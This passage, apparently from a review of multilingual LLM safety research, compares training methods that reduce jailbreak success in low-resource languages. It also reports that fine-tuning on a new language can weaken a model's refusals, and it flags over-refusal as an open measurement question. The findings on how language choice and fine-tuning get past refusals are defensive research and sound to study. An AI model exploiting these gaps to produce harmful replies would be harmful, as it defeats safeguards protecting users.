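General ability changed little. Llama's average score in the six other languages fell from 45.4 to 44.7 on a knowledge test and rose from 40.1 to 44.7 in mathematics. The English attack success rate also fell, from 14.6% to 2.2%, although the objective was supposed to leave English much as it was. MPO may therefore have made the model more likely to refuse in general, as well as transferring its English behaviour to other languages. The main results don't include a test of harmless requests, which would help check this.

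MPO depends on having one language in which the model strongly prefers safe replies. When Zhao and colleagues used the preference gap in Swahili as the target instead, the average attack success rate against Llama rose from 31.9% to 44.5%. For Qwen2.5, Chinese worked better than English as the target language.

The reward gap may also depend on the tokenizer. Suppose a model assigns the same total probabilities to a pair of replies in two languages, but the tokenizer splits both replies into twice as many tokens in one language. The gap in that language will be half as large, even though the model's overall preference is the same. Some of the low values in languages such as Bengali could therefore reflect token splitting, and matching the English gap would then require a stronger overall preference than in English.

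*How I Aligned Your Model* retested a public MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail and found no improvement. Outside English, the MPO model gave harmful replies to 3.9% of requests, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama and 0.9% for the version trained on templates. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, while the retest measured how often replies were harmful. MPO may have replaced many vague or irrelevant replies with clear refusals without preventing many harmful ones.

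### English requests with refusals in other languages

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, first tested whether models fail because of the language of the request or the language of the reply. They gave Llama-3-8B harmful requests involving Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in three arrangements:

| Request | Reply | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource language | Same language | 18.8% |
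| English | Low-resource language | 13.0% |
| Low-resource language | English | 2.9% |

The model often failed to refuse even English requests when it had to reply in Swahili or another low-resource language. This supports the view that models can recognise harm and still not refuse. The comparison covers only requests for which the model replied in the right language in all three arrangements, so the results may not hold for other requests.

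Their training method therefore keeps the requests in English and changes only the language of the refusals. Each example consists of an English request, an instruction to answer in another language, and a standard refusal in that language. Training makes the refusal more likely by reducing

loss = −log P(refusal in language *L* | instruction to answer in *L* + English request)

Combining 50 requests from AdvBench with ten languages gave 500 examples. The models were then tested on MultiJail, where the requests themselves are in different languages. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B in percent, with one knowledge score for English and another averaged over five other languages.

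| Training | Attack success, all languages | Attack success, low-resource | Knowledge, English | Knowledge, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| Translated requests and refusals | 1.1 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 25.2 |
| Self-Defence | 7.9 | 16.4 | 54.0 | 32.5 |
| English as Defense Proxy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 61.0 | 44.2 |

The method was the safest of the four and preserved the most knowledge. On a DeepSeek model, it lowered the attack success rate from 22.4% to 0.9% and changed neither knowledge score by more than one point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that English requests activate safety knowledge the model already has, so training needs to change the weights less. In Swahili and Javanese, English refusal words such as "Sorry" appeared among the model's most likely next tokens about four times as often when the request was in English.

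Over-refusal is the main uncertainty, because every training example is a refusal. The knowledge scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but exam questions rarely sound dangerous, so they don't test whether it refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Requests of that kind, such as those in the template dataset, would be a better test. The English knowledge test has only 100 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little.

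Other methods edit the model directly. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one that changes a small set of safety-related weights and another that copies layers from a safer model into a model specialised in a low-resource language. Like the latent gate, these methods need far less new training data, but they can't teach a model to recognise local dangers it hasn't already learned about.

### How later fine-tuning can undo the training

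A model that reliably refuses harmful requests at release may stop doing so after someone adapts it to a new language. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless data in Newari, a language of Nepal with little training text, and in two invented languages. This weakened the models' refusals, including GPT-4's, so the effect isn't limited to small open models.

Upadhayay and Behzadan examined the models' internal activity and concluded that fine-tuning had made producing the new language a higher priority than refusing. However, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even without introducing a new language, so the new language may be only part of the cause.

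The PLLuM results fit this finding, although those models had much more training. The version of Llama trained only to follow Polish instructions was far less safe than the original, while the version with preference training was safer than both.

People who adapt a model to isiZulu or Newari therefore need to retest its refusals, in English as well as in the new language. They may also need to repeat some of the safety training. Apertus answered 1.5% of harmful requests when training on the template data started from the base model, and 1.4% when it started from the finished chat model. This suggests that developers can add such data at different stages, but the study didn't include a model whose refusals had already weakened from learning a new language.
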